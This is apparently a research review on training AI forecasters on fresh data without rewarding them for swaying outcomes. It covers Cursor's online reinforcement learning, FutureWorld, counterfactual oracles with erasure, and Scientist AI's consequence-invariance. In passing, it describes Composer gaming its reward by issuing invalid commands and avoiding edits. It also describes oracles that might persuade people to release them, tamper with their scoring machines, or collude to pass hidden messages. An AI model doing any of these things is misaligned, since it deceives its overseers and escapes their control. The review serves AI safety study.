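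The choice of search service seems to make little difference. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* covers a tournament from January to April 2026 in which eleven bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search arrangements. Their scores were so close that chance could explain the differences. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how well frontier models of different ages forecast the same events with the same modern search tools, which would matter most for premise 2.

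### Products that train on their users' reactions

Online advertising and recommendation systems have long trained on their users' clicks. Some coding assistants built on language models now do something similar. Cursor, which makes one of them, has published details of two systems.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes a model that predicts a programmer's next action and may show the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor uses the acceptances and rejections to train it by reinforcement learning. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so training favours showing one only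 when p is above 25%. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of opportunities stayed the same, the total number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Programmers had fewer unwanted interruptions, which is an improvement, but it came mainly from withholding weak suggestions rather than from newer information about software.

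Cursor also updates so often mainly because of its training method, not because of staleness. The method uses the current model's own behaviour to estimate how to improve it. After each update, the existing data describes the previous model, so the company has to release the new one to collect data on how users respond to it. A forecasting vendor that used this method would have the same reason to retrain quickly, even if the world weren't changing.

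Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor converts billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, adjusts the model's parameters, and tests the new version before releasing it. In a controlled comparison, edits by the improved model stayed in users' code 2.28% more often. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

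Jackson and colleagues explain that they don't simulate all this because, although a company can build a convincing copy of a programmer's computer, copying the programmer is much harder. Using real reactions avoids the errors of a simulated user. This is a stronger argument for premise 4 than low cost, because a forecasting company would face the same difficulty if it wanted to know what customers do with its answers.

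Both systems learn from reactions that their own outputs cause. A programmer can press Tab to accept a suggestion only after it appears, and the displayed code may change what the programmer writes next. If the suggestion is treated as a released prediction of the next action, the update is an outcome gradient. This is mostly harmless for a coding assistant, because a helpful suggestion is supposed to change what the user does.

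Composer's training also shows how easily such a reward can teach a model the wrong behavior. Cursor at first discarded cases in which the model had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Training then made Composer more likely to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, because those failures were discarded. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the reward. A similar failure would be harder to catch in a forecaster than in a coding model, whose users can see that it hasn't written any code. If a forecaster warned that a bank would fail and the bank then failed, depositors couldn't tell whether it would have survived without the warning.

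Cursor's experience is also a limited guide to forecasting because its feedback is so plentiful and fast. Composer usually gets a response within an hour, while a forecast about next year's inflation takes a year to score. In 2025 Jain called Cursor's practice unusual and wrote that most other language model providers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label data, and released new models every few months. GitHub, for instance, improved a similar feature of its Copilot assistant through a series of major model releases.

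### FutureWorld's daily loop

*FutureWorld* is the clearest attempt to train forecasting agents daily on outcomes. Each evening, Han and colleagues update the agents on the previous evening's forecasts. Software gathers candidate events from 72 websites and writes about 2,000 yes-or-no questions a day. Language models remove questions that are trivial, unsafe or impossible to settle from public evidence, and the software then selects 500, balanced across subjects.

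The agent attempts each question four times. Once the outcome is known, each attempt receives the negative of its Brier score as its reward. An attempt with no valid probability receives −1, the worst possible reward. The update then compares the four attempts with one another.

The penalty for invalid answers closes the loophole that broken commands opened in Composer's training. But the system also discards any question whose outcome isn't available on time, which leaves another gap. Over five days, 35.65% of questions had no outcome available at the scheduled hour. Waiting another day would have reduced the share to 20%. For weather and sports results, discarding questions only wastes data. But if people acted on the forecasts, a wrong forecast could delay the outcome past the deadline and so avoid its penalty.

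Han and colleagues trained three agents for eight days, starting from the open models Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They saved a copy of each agent after each day and tested all the copies on the same later batch of questions. Accuracy generally rose with more days of training, while Brier scores and calibration errors (the gaps between stated probabilities and how often the events happen) fell. Using the same questions for every copy mattered because the mix of questions changes from day to day. When the researchers tested six leading commercial agents over four days on a related benchmark, all six did substantially worse on the third day.

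They also compared each agent before and after training on one day of that benchmark, with overall scores from 0 to 100. They chose relatively easy questions because both trained and untrained agents failed the hard ones. The agent based on DeepSeek-R1 improved from 13.57 to 34.53, and the one based on Qwen2.5-3B from 0 to 43.72, while the Qwen3-4B agent fell from 54.96 to 52.08. The untrained Qwen2.5-3B scored 0 largely because it failed to put its answers in the required format, so some of the improvement came from learning to follow instructions.

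The untrained copy, which served as a frozen control, did worse. But this comparison can't show that *fresh* outcomes caused the improvement, because the experiment had no agent that trained for the same number of steps on older questions. The gain could equally have come from general practice at searching and estimating probabilities.

General practice is the likelier explanation. Every copy could search the live web on the day of the test, so the untrained agent had access to the same news as the others. Eight days is also very little time for the relation between evidence and outcomes to change. The outcomes themselves contain little information. About 320 questions a day had a result in time for training, or some 2,600 over eight days, and each yes-or-no result contains at most one bit. Together they contain about as much information as fifty words of plain text. The system also excludes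 the retrieved web pages from the training signal, although an agent could still absorb some facts through the reasoning it writes about them.

Han and colleagues describe no outside readers of the agents' forecasts, so the experiment is no evidence that daily outcome training makes predictors manipulative. It does show that such training can take little compute for small models, since two A100 graphics processors were enough. The related benchmark includes questions whose outcomes a published forecast might affect. For example, one asks which words Google will say during its next earnings call, and an executive who had read the forecast could decide to say them.

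### How the leading forecasters of 2026 stay current

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the best forecasting systems come from start-ups and hobbyists who build on the major AI companies' large language models. The bots read the news much as human forecasters do, but faster and more widely.

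The start-ups compete largely over what their systems read and how they organize the research. Mantic, a British company, gives its system paywalled specialist data. Preseen is trying to score the track records of news commentators to decide which ones to use. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a writer who works with Preseen, reports that Preseen's agent interpreted Amharic election results from Ethiopian government documents for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. Preseen came third in the Cup's spring edition. The main lesson from the *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* of 39 developers was that the program around the model matters much more once everybody is using a frontier model.

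These companies also learn from mistakes without waiting for new events. They give a system a snapshot of the information available at some past date, ask it about an event that has since happened, and see how different instructions change its answer. Unlike a person, the system can try again without remembering the result. Its answers can't affect the event, which is already over.

Some developers also adjust the model's parameters. Han and colleagues describe how Jeen and others at Mantic trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 already resolved questions, using rewards based on the Brier score. The model improved notably on Metaculus questions. They also describe a system from UniPat AI that trains daily but rewards the quality of the agent's research, judged against a list of criteria, rather than whether its forecast came true. A developer can therefore train a model daily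 without rewarding it for correct forecasts, and can use such rewards with questions that have already resolved.

Forecasting companies get much of their systems' recent knowledge from the firms that make the underlying models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialized forecasters. If so, a start-up that switched its existing program to a newer general model would gain more recent knowledge and probably better reasoning. A six-month lead would also be a weak reason for a start-up to build its own elaborate training system.

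A newer underlying model does cause one problem for developers who train on past questions. The model may already have learned the results of events from before its training data ended, so questions about those events are poor exercises. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* counts this among the main obstacles to training forecasters, since it greatly reduces the supply of usable questions. Each new underlying model makes another stretch of history unusable and recent outcomes more valuable. This pushes developers towards something like FutureWorld's daily stream, though not necessarily towards using scores given to answers that customers have read.

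No leading forecasting company appears to have said that it trains on such scores. This is weak evidence that none does, since start-ups have reasons not to publish everything they do. But these companies already have the kind of customers that the argument gives reason to worry about. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a co-founder of Preseen says hedge funds are the quickest to buy, and Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane thinks AI forecasts are probably already having a small effect on markets because customers use them in trading decisions. Mantic also tells a large American company which regulatory developments are likely in its sector, and has worked for the British government.

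### How well premises 2 to 4 hold up

Premise 2 has fairly good support on the direction of the effect. Older models do worse on newer questions and newer text, and giving models news articles didn't remove the decline in the one study that tested this over several years. The size of the decline is much less certain. The forecasting measurements come from 2023 and 2024 models with weak search tools, and they partly reflect lost memories and refusals. The decline may be close to zero for subjects that change slowly.

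Premise 3 is plausible for traders, who have little use for last year's probabilities. But most of the evidence comes from people selling forecasts, and it shows demand for answers that reflect current events. If a frozen model with a good search program provides those answers, customers have no reason to care when its parameters were last updated.

Premise 4 has the weakest support. Cursor's products show that a company will train on reactions to its own outputs when feedback is quick and plentiful, and FutureWorld shows that daily training on forecast outcomes is technically possible. Neither shows that such training is the best way to keep a forecaster current, and the companies at the top of the 2026 tournaments describe other methods. A fair test would train one copy of a forecaster on last week's outcomes and another on an equal number of older questions that it couldn't have memorized,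 then have both answer new questions for several months with the same search tools. Any lasting advantage of the first copy would be the value of fresh outcomes. Even a large advantage would support premise 4 only if the outcomes had to come from questions whose answers customers had already seen.

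## Oracles scored only on answers that nobody read

A developer could train a predictor on fresh outcomes without rewarding it for influencing them by scoring only the forecasts that no customer saw. Armstrong and O'Rourke worked out how to do this in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), a version of the paper that introduced the erasure event. They call the design a counterfactual oracle because it predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer.

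The design is meant for a worst case in which the oracle is an agent that maximizes reward, at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it, and release would bring it the highest reward available. Because this oracle, unlike Scientist AI, may have goals, the design has to ensure that nothing readers do can earn it any reward.

### How the erasure works

1. A user asks about a measurable quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months, and specifies where software can later look up the true value.
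2. The oracle commits to an answer o, which stays sealed.
3. A random draw decides whether an erasure event E happens. Its probability ε is small.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then does the user read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. Software waits for the value of F, scores the answer against it and gives the oracle the score as its reward.

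The reward is R = I_E · S(F, o), where I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. For a bank closure, S can be the negative of the Brier score. If the bank closes with probability q when nobody has seen a forecast, the expected reward for answering p is

−ε[q(1 − q) + (p − q)²]

The function f(p), which described how depositors react to a published forecast, no longer appears. The derivative is now −2ε(p − q), without the term that rewarded influence, so the oracle does best by answering q.

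Suppose the bank from the earlier examples has a 30% chance of closing if nobody reads a forecast. An unread answer of 1 then has an expected Brier score of 0.70, compared with 0.20 when depositors read it. An unread answer of 0.3 has an expected score of 0.21.

The reward for answers that people read could be any constant, since a constant gives the oracle no reason to prefer one reaction to another. But the draw that determines which answers people read has to be unpredictable. If the oracle could tell which answers people would read, it would have no incentive to make those answers accurate.

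Sealing also matters for the choice of scoring rule. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a general formula, S = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o), where g is any strictly convex function. With g(o) = o², this equals F² − (F − o)², which is the negative squared error plus F², a term the oracle can affect only if people read its answer. For the original bank, a published forecast of 1 would score 0.60 on average and a published forecast of 0 would score 0, because F² adds a point whenever the bank closes.

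Everitt and colleagues draw the design as two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. The reward depends only on the copy where nobody reads the answer, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the real world, where people do.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the prediction, company number i earns 26 − i. If investors read it, the company earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. They trained the network only on predictions that nobody read. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on predictions that investors read did not. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody read the prediction, even a perfect counterfactual oracle would predict 6, and the company would earn 7.8 if investors read that prediction. The self-consistent forecast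 would be 10.5, but this training does not reward the oracle for giving it.

### Training that never has to stop

Wei Dai (2019), a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, explained in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* how a counterfactual oracle translates into ordinary machine learning. An erasure selects the current question as a training example. The developer keeps the oracle's output hidden until the correct label exists, measures the distance between the two and updates the parameters. This online training continues for as long as the oracle is in use, so the developer doesn't have to freeze the oracle, and it can eventually adjust to changes in the world.

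In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposes much the same method as a remedy for stale training data. He suggests labelling a random subset of the cases a system handles in use, and choosing each case only after the system has responded to it. If the system can't predict which cases will be chosen, it can't behave well on those and badly on the others. Christiano expects cheaper methods to be enough for most purposes. When forecasts change events, his guarantee covers how the system answers but not how accurate the published answers are. For example, the bank might close more often after a published forecast than after a sealed one.

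Scoring an oracle only on answers that nobody read avoids premise 4, the claim that the cheapest or best way to stay current is to train on how released answers turned out. Such a counterfactual oracle can train every day on the outcomes of real customers' questions without any outcome gradient, even if the developer uses reinforcement learning.

Erasure also makes drift easier to handle. Retraining on published forecasts took several rounds to settle. But if a bank's risk when nobody reads the forecast falls from 0.3 to 0.2, erased cases reflect the new risk immediately, unless earlier forecasts have lastingly changed how depositors behave. The oracle still needs enough of these cases to learn the new figure. Wei Dai warns that an oracle built with current techniques might perform very badly, perhaps even harmfully, while it adjusts.

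### What fresh labels cost

If a vendor answers 2,000 questions a day and ε = 1%, it withholds and scores 20 answers a day. Estimating a rate near one half with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 100 labels, because √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05. Halving the standard error takes four times as many.

| Erasure probability ε | Answers withheld and scored per day | Days to reach a standard error of 0.05 | Days to reach a standard error of 0.025 |
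| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 200 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1% | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 50 | 200 |

These figures are for a single rate across all questions. Tracking ten equally common subjects separately would take ten times as long. The vendor also has to wait for the events to resolve, so with ε = 1% and questions about events three months away, the first 100 labels would take about 95 days. Training on published answers would require the same three-month wait but then provide 2,000 labels a day instead of 20. The vendor would have to withhold 16% of its answers to get the roughly 320 outcomes a day that FutureWorld trained on.

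A hundred labels might be enough to show that an oracle has become overconfident, but the oracle would still have to learn about recent events from news searches or web text. Lowering ε to please customers slows even the correction of overconfidence. Hudson makes a similar point about decision makers who occasionally act at random to keep a predictor honest. If they do so with arbitrarily small probability, the predictor needs an arbitrarily large amount of training data.

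Each label also leaves a customer without an answer. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) discusses a similar trade-off in medicine, using a score that estimates the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy involving high blood pressure. Doctors can prescribe aspirin to women with high scores, which lowers their risk. If researchers later refit the score to everyone's records, the treated women's better outcomes make the warning signs look less serious, and the new score underestimates the risk.

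The paper proposes a holdout set, a group of randomly chosen patients who get the best care available without a score. Researchers then fit the next score to this group. They can't simply use patients who received a score but no treatment, because the score helped determine which patients went untreated.

A larger holdout set makes the next score more accurate but leaves more patients without one. Under the paper's assumptions, a holdout strategy can keep the combined loss from growing faster than N^(2/3), where N is the number of people. If the loss grew at exactly that rate, a population 1,000 times larger would have 100 times the total loss, or a tenth as much per person. If a method leaves a fixed average error in the score, its loss grows in proportion to N. If forecasting works similarly, erasure would be less of a burden for large vendors than for small ones.

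*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management (2024)* accepts that a holdout set may be best for patients as a whole but argues that this may not justify using one, particularly without informed consent. Withholding a score must not expose patients to an unacceptable risk of harm. A forecasting vendor should be able to get consent more easily, because it can state the erasure rate in its contract and refund customers who lose an answer.

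But customers would probably ask the vendor to exempt urgent questions. The oracle's answers to those questions would never be scored, so if it could tell which questions were exempt, the vendor would lose the guarantee on the ones customers cared about most.

Forecasts also differ from medical scores because many customers may ask about the same event. If 50 hedge funds ask about one bank and the vendor withholds the answer from only one, the other 49 can still act on it. The vendor has to withhold the answer from all 50 to get a single valid label.

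### The answer describes a world where nobody read it

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Heitzig considers this a basic flaw, because people who ask a question intend to read the answer. If the outcome depends on what they believe after reading it, the prediction may not hold.

In the bank example, the oracle answers 0.3, the probability of closure when nobody reads a forecast. When depositors read it, the probability rises to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38. The oracle had no incentive to manipulate anyone, but its forecast is still 8 percentage points too low. Publishing a corrected forecast of 0.38 would raise the probability again.

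For questions about the weather, or about prices that a customer's trades are too small to affect, the probability of an outcome is the same whether or not anyone reads the answer. The objection matters most when readers have a lot of influence over the outcome, which is also when erasure is most useful.

The unread probability can be the right one, depending on what the reader needs it for. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat patients in proportion to their scores, a score of 30% could be self-consistent, because it leads to a mild treatment that leaves the patient with a 30% risk. But a doctor deciding how much treatment the patient needs would do better to know the untreated risk of 50%.

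Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, similarly argues that people who ask an oracle about future risks want self-negating prophecies, which prompt them to prevent the predicted outcome. A regulator deciding whether to rescue a bank could use the unread probability in this way. But a depositor deciding whether to withdraw money needs to know whether the bank will survive after other depositors have read the forecast, so Heitzig's objection holds for the depositor.

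For some questions, an unread answer can be scored only if people make arrangements in advance. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. If doctors would try the treatment only on the oracle's recommendation, nobody would try it after an erasure, and the software would have no result to score the answer against. The doctors have to commit to testing the treatment even when the answer stays hidden.

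### Asking again, or asking another oracle

Users whose answer is erased might ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid them from asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If users did this, the first oracle would be predicting what happens when only its own answer is hidden, but users want to know what happens when both answers are hidden.

Asking the same system again can bring back the reward for influence. Suppose the oracle answers p and the vendor erases it. The customer asks again, the oracle gives the same answer, and this time the vendor publishes it. The vendor then scores the erased p against what happens to a bank whose depositors have read p. If this happens regularly, the average scores are the same as for published forecasts, and reinforcement learning would again favour an answer of 1 for the original bank, even though nobody saw the scored copies.

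Armstrong announced the design in a post called *Oracle paper*, where a reader suggested having the oracle assume that its future answers would also be erased. Armstrong replied that if users ask n times, the probability that every answer is erased is εⁿ. Under that assumption, the oracle's answers would describe a world in which a very frustrated user had asked repeatedly and learned nothing. With ε = 1% and three requests, the probability is one in a million. A vendor whose customers asked 2,000 questions a day, up to three times each, would see all three answers to a question erased about once every 500 days. Armstrong preferred lowering ε to allowing repeated requests, but this also makes the oracle learn more slowly.

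In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes expect users to get around a ban by rephrasing the question or breaking it into parts. They also note that answers to different questions can be related. A vendor might erase its forecast that a bank will close but publish a forecast that the bank's shares will lose 90% of their value, and depositors would infer that the bank might close.

One remedy is to hide related answers together. Armstrong and O'Rourke let a single erasure cover many questions, with a reward equal to the sum of their scores. In the extreme case, a vendor with ε = 1% would publish nothing on about one day in a hundred. It would still average 20 labels a day, but in batches of 2,000 about 100 days apart, each reflecting a single day's news. On those days, customers would also still have the previous day's forecasts.

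But a vendor can't hide its competitors' answers. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle that forecasts semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what will happen if its own answer stays hidden, but people can still read the other oracle's answer.

The same problem arises if two vendors forecast bank closures and depositors react to whichever forecast they can see. If one oracle publishes 0.3, the other learns from its own erased cases that banks close 38% of the time. When it publishes 0.38, the first learns to answer 0.428, and both eventually approach 0.5. Together they reach a self-consistent forecast, as ordinary retraining would, and if there are several such forecasts, they may settle on a harmful one. This isn't an outcome gradient, because neither oracle gains from its own influence. Many forecasting companies build on the same language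 models, so their oracles might also tend to give the same answers, which would be more like asking one oracle twice.

A comment on Wei Dai's post suggests that the oracles would need to share a random draw, so that they all hid their answers to a question at once. Competing vendors would have to agree on which questions counted as the same and when to withhold answers from their customers.

### What the training leaves undetermined

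Even if every erasure works as intended, systems with different aims could get the same training scores. Rubi and Johannes start with an oracle that learns only from historical data, where its own answers never affected the outcomes. It might learn to predict what will happen after people read its answer, or what would happen if nobody read it. Either aim would fit the historical data equally well, and their predictions would differ only once the oracle was in use.

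Training on erased answers helps separate these possibilities, because it teaches the system to answer as though nobody will read its output, even when someone probably will. But it doesn't provide labels for every counterfactual that might be safer. For example, an oracle could predict a world in which it didn't exist, but people in that world might build another oracle, and the first would then have to predict the second one's answers too. A world in which no oracle could exist would avoid this problem, but it would be very different from ours, and Rubi and Johannes know of no way to train an oracle to predict it. A reader suggested a less drastic assumption, that oracles exist but nobody can ever read their predictions.

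Training may also leave it unclear whether the oracle will maximize its score on each answer separately or its total score over many. An oracle that maximized its total score might give a less accurate answer if people who read it would then make later questions easier to predict. In the discussion of *Oracle paper*, Armstrong replied that designers choose the reward and can restrict it to a single episode, meaning one question and its answer.

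Commenters on Wei Dai's post discuss whether training would produce such a system. Christiano says that most commonly used algorithms are known to optimize reward within each episode, at least roughly. Ofer gives a counterexample in which an algorithm randomizes all of a model's parameters whenever the model fails and leaves them unchanged when it succeeds. The algorithm uses only the result of the current episode, but the models that last longest are those that help themselves succeed in later episodes.

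Wei Dai argues that online gradient descent should instead push a model away from sacrificing its current score to improve future ones. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger thinks training could still produce far-sighted models if they are simpler or easier to find. Rubi and Johannes think it is plausible that many training procedures produce short-sighted oracles by default, but they know of no way to guarantee or test this.

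Selecting between versions could make the problem worse, as it did in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. Suppose a company gives several counterfactual oracles to separate groups of customers and, after six months, keeps the one with the best scores on erased answers. That version may have won because the answers its customers did read made their later behaviour easier to predict. The company would then be selecting for influence, even though every score came from an erased answer.

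The scoring system is another weak point. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Alex Turner objected that a physical machine computes the score, so a capable oracle might try to tamper with it. Wei Dai thought the risk seemed much smaller if the machine only compared a stored answer with an independent label. He also warned that an oracle might predict a hostile group's takeover of its source of training labels and give answers that benefit that group. An oracle that keeps learning needs a trustworthy source of labels for as long as it is in use, whereas a frozen predictor needs one only during training.

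### Getting more from each answer

Some variants try to learn from the answers that customers do read. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019), the oracle receives a series of observations and predicts the next one. Whenever the vendor erases a prediction, a marker in the history records the erasure. The oracle always predicts the next observation as if the marker were present, even when the vendor then publishes the prediction.

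The history contains published rounds as well as erased ones, so in principle the oracle can learn about changes in the world from both. If it learned only from erased rounds, then with ε = 1%, 99% of the outcomes after deployment would provide no training signal. The published outcomes would be used as outcome labels, and the oracle would not get credit for influencing them. It still needs some erased rounds to learn what happens when the marker is present.

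Armstrong also suggests comparing the predictions with and without the marker to estimate how much an answer could influence the outcome. If the oracle knew that depositors would read a forecast of 0.3, it should estimate the bank's risk at 0.3 with the marker and 0.38 without it. The vendor could take a large gap as a warning that publishing the forecast could change the outcome.

Holtman's system never has to erase a real answer. It learns a model of the world from everything it observes, then makes a copy of that model in which people always see a blank screen instead of an answer. It chooses the answer that best predicts events in the copy and shows that answer to real users. The original model can keep learning from current events.

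Real users never see a blank screen, so the system has no direct evidence of how they would behave if they did. Holtman proposes using occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that gave them no more information about the current question than a blank screen would. The system must then identify which questions are unrelated, which could be hard, as the forecasts of a bank's closure and its share price show. The vendor never has to withhold an answer from a customer, but it loses a direct test of whether the unread predictions are accurate.

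*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks (2025)*, an earlier description of Scientist AI, proposes asking the predictor to assume that its output has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it immediately. This also avoids withholding answers. But if the assumption contradicts the predictor's training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could appear valid. The paper suggests using a second copy of the predictor to check whether showing people the answer might cause harm.

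Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, whose answers people can always read but which must choose each answer from a short list. The designers list only answers they believe are safe, so that the oracle can't write a message persuading someone to release it. If the list contains companies, for example, the oracle's reward might be (|L| − r)/(|L| − 1), where |L| is the number of companies and r is the rank of its chosen company by stock performance over the following week. The reward ranges from 1 for the best-performing company to 0 for the worst.

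Such an oracle would be the easiest to keep current, because every answer produces a label. A vendor could train on all 2,000 answers a day without withholding any. But people have read all of those answers, so reinforcement learning on them creates the outcome gradient that erasure was meant to prevent. The short list limits how the oracle can influence people, but the training still rewards it for doing so.

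The bank example shows that a short list of permitted forecasts may help little. Suppose the list is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A forecast of 0.3 scores best if nobody reads it, but if depositors read the forecast, 0.1 and 0.9 have the best expected Brier score, 0.218, and the self-consistent forecast of 0.5 has the worst, 0.25. The oracle would still score best by pushing the bank towards survival or closure.

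Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which publication doesn't change which answer is best. They also warn that several safe answers could combine into a dangerous message. For example, if designers trust messages of at most 5 bits, they might ask two oracles for 5 bits each to choose among 1,024 possibilities. Unless people can verify and reward the first half before requesting the second, the oracles could cooperate on a harmful 10-bit message. A vendor that answered 2,000 questions a day about events three months away would, at any time, have about 180,000 answers whose outcomes weren't yet known.

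## How the Scientist AI proposal takes in new data

Scientist AI's developers would train a predictor to explain a fixed collection of records, deploy it, and add newer records only when they start another training run. They would not score the answers it releases, whereas a counterfactual oracle learns from live questions through scores on the few answers that nobody read. Whether customers would accept this depends on how well the predictor handles new situations between runs, and on how much developers can shorten the time between runs without invalidating the safety argument.

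*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed the design, and Bengio and colleagues gave it formal definitions in 2026.

### What the predictor learns from

In a step called contextualization, software rewrites every source as a true statement before training. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems become plain statements of fact. Almost everything else becomes a record that somebody said something, with the source and date attached. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards at 9.8 m/s². The dataset would record only that the society made this claim in 2025, which is true whether or not the claim itself is true.

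The predictor then has to explain why people said these things. For every recorded claim, training makes it consider the truth of the claim as one possible explanation. For example, a newspaper might report that a bank is short of cash because this is true, or because a rival started a rumour. A component called the Explainer generates such hidden causes, and the predictor gives each a probability. Users should be able to ask whether the bank is short of cash and get the predictor's estimate, rather than a guess at what a journalist would write.

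The dataset D_n is a sequence of n such records. Training starts from a prior, P₀, which spreads probability over a very wide range of causal models of the world and favours simpler ones. The target is the Bayesian posterior

P_n(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D_n)

which is the probability of a statement y in a context x, given the prior and the records. The training objective J is zero only if the predictor Q matches P_n on every query. More computing power brings Q closer to P_n, but P_n depends on the data, so even a perfectly trained predictor goes stale.

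### Keeping consequences out of training

Bengio and colleagues give both an informal and a formal version of consequence-invariance. Under the informal version, nothing in the objective, the update rule or the choice between saved versions of a predictor may reward or penalize it for the consequences of releasing its answers. This applies to actual, predicted and desired consequences.

A system could learn to steer outcomes from predicted consequences alone, without interacting with the real world. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the design, Bengio (2025) therefore ruled out both online reinforcement learning on real-world prediction errors and "anticipated interactions", in which an AI works out how biased predictions might reduce its own errors later.

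The formal version relies on a kind of symmetry. A shuffle, σ, is a reversible relabelling of possible worlds that leaves the past alone and preserves the prior probability of every event. Swapping heads and tails on a future coin toss is a simple case. The definition then has three parts:

- A predictor is consequence-invariant if relabelling a question doesn't change its answer, so that Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).
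- An objective is consequence-invariant if it gives a predictor and its relabelled version the same loss, so that J(Q) = J(σQ).
- A training process is consequence-invariant if ν(σQ_t | σQ_{t−1}) = ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1}), where ν is the probability of moving from one predictor to the next in a single update.

The design requires this symmetry of the objective and the training process, but not of every predictor produced during training, because an untrained network's errors will almost certainly favour some futures by accident. Training moves the predictor towards the posterior P_n, which has the symmetry and so favours none of the interchangeable futures.

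A random walk illustrates what the symmetry prevents. A marker on a number line moves one step left or right each turn, and its chance of moving right equals the published forecast, as long as that forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range comes true, so a predictor could be perfectly accurate while steering the marker to +5 and keeping it there. But left and right are mirror images in this world, so a consequence-invariant predictor that pulls the marker towards +5 from one side must pull it equally towards −5 from the other. It therefore can't keep the marker at +5, but it could still keep it at 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

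Bengio and colleagues argue that any objective rewarding a particular outcome, such as a bank's survival, breaks the formal condition. That argument applies less clearly to a live Brier score, which for the original bank rewarded a push towards closure exactly as much as a push towards survival. They leave the precise relationship between the formal condition and the informal rule to future work. For questions about updating, the informal rule is clearer, and it forbids giving a predictor credit for how its published forecasts turned out.

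### Separating explanations from forecasts

One way to follow the informal rule is to split the objective:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D_n) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

Q_past contains the predictor's beliefs about the records and what caused them, and Q_future contains its forecasts. The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when calculating an update.

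Suppose the predictor has learned from old bank runs that depositors react strongly to warnings. If its forecast for next week disagrees with that belief, the second term changes the forecast and leaves the belief alone. Without the stop-gradient, training could also change the belief to fit the forecast. It might then keep a belief that makes the future look easy to predict, even though another belief explains the records better.

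This scheme needs no outcomes for the forecasts, because J_future only checks whether they follow from the mechanisms the predictor inferred from the past. Bengio and colleagues say they have not yet analysed whether the split is enough to satisfy the formal definition.

### When new records may enter

During a training run, the developer may not add the observed consequences of the predictor's released answers to the dataset D_n, or use them in the objective. The developer must also choose between saved versions of the predictor using only measurements derived from D_n. A later run may use a larger dataset D_{n′}, which contains all of D_n and may include those consequences as ordinary contextualized records.

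For the bank that closed after a published warning with a probability of 0.8, one record would contain the warning and another would contain the newspaper's report of the closure. Neither would include a score for the forecast.

In the proposal's mathematics, each released answer is labeled with the number n of the dataset it was based on. The allowed causal models let an answer affect later records but never its own dataset. By the next run, the old answer and its effects are in the past, which the shuffles don't change. A predictor might still try to influence the contents of a later dataset, but Bengio and colleagues point out that the current run wouldn't reward it for doing so.

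Records of published warnings can also make retraining settle faster. When the bank's formula drifted to 0.1 + 0.6p, ordinary retraining needed several rounds to approach the new self-consistent forecast. A Scientist AI predictor that had already estimated from those records how strongly depositors react would need to re-estimate only the baseline, which had fallen. The surrounding software could then solve q = 0.1 + 0.6q and publish 0.25 straight away.

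### Answering new questions between runs

The context x in a query can include recent news. Any new document must first go through contextualization, so the predictor would receive "the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked for emergency funding" and estimate how likely the report is to be true. The predictor keeps no memory between queries, so the software has to supply the news again each time.

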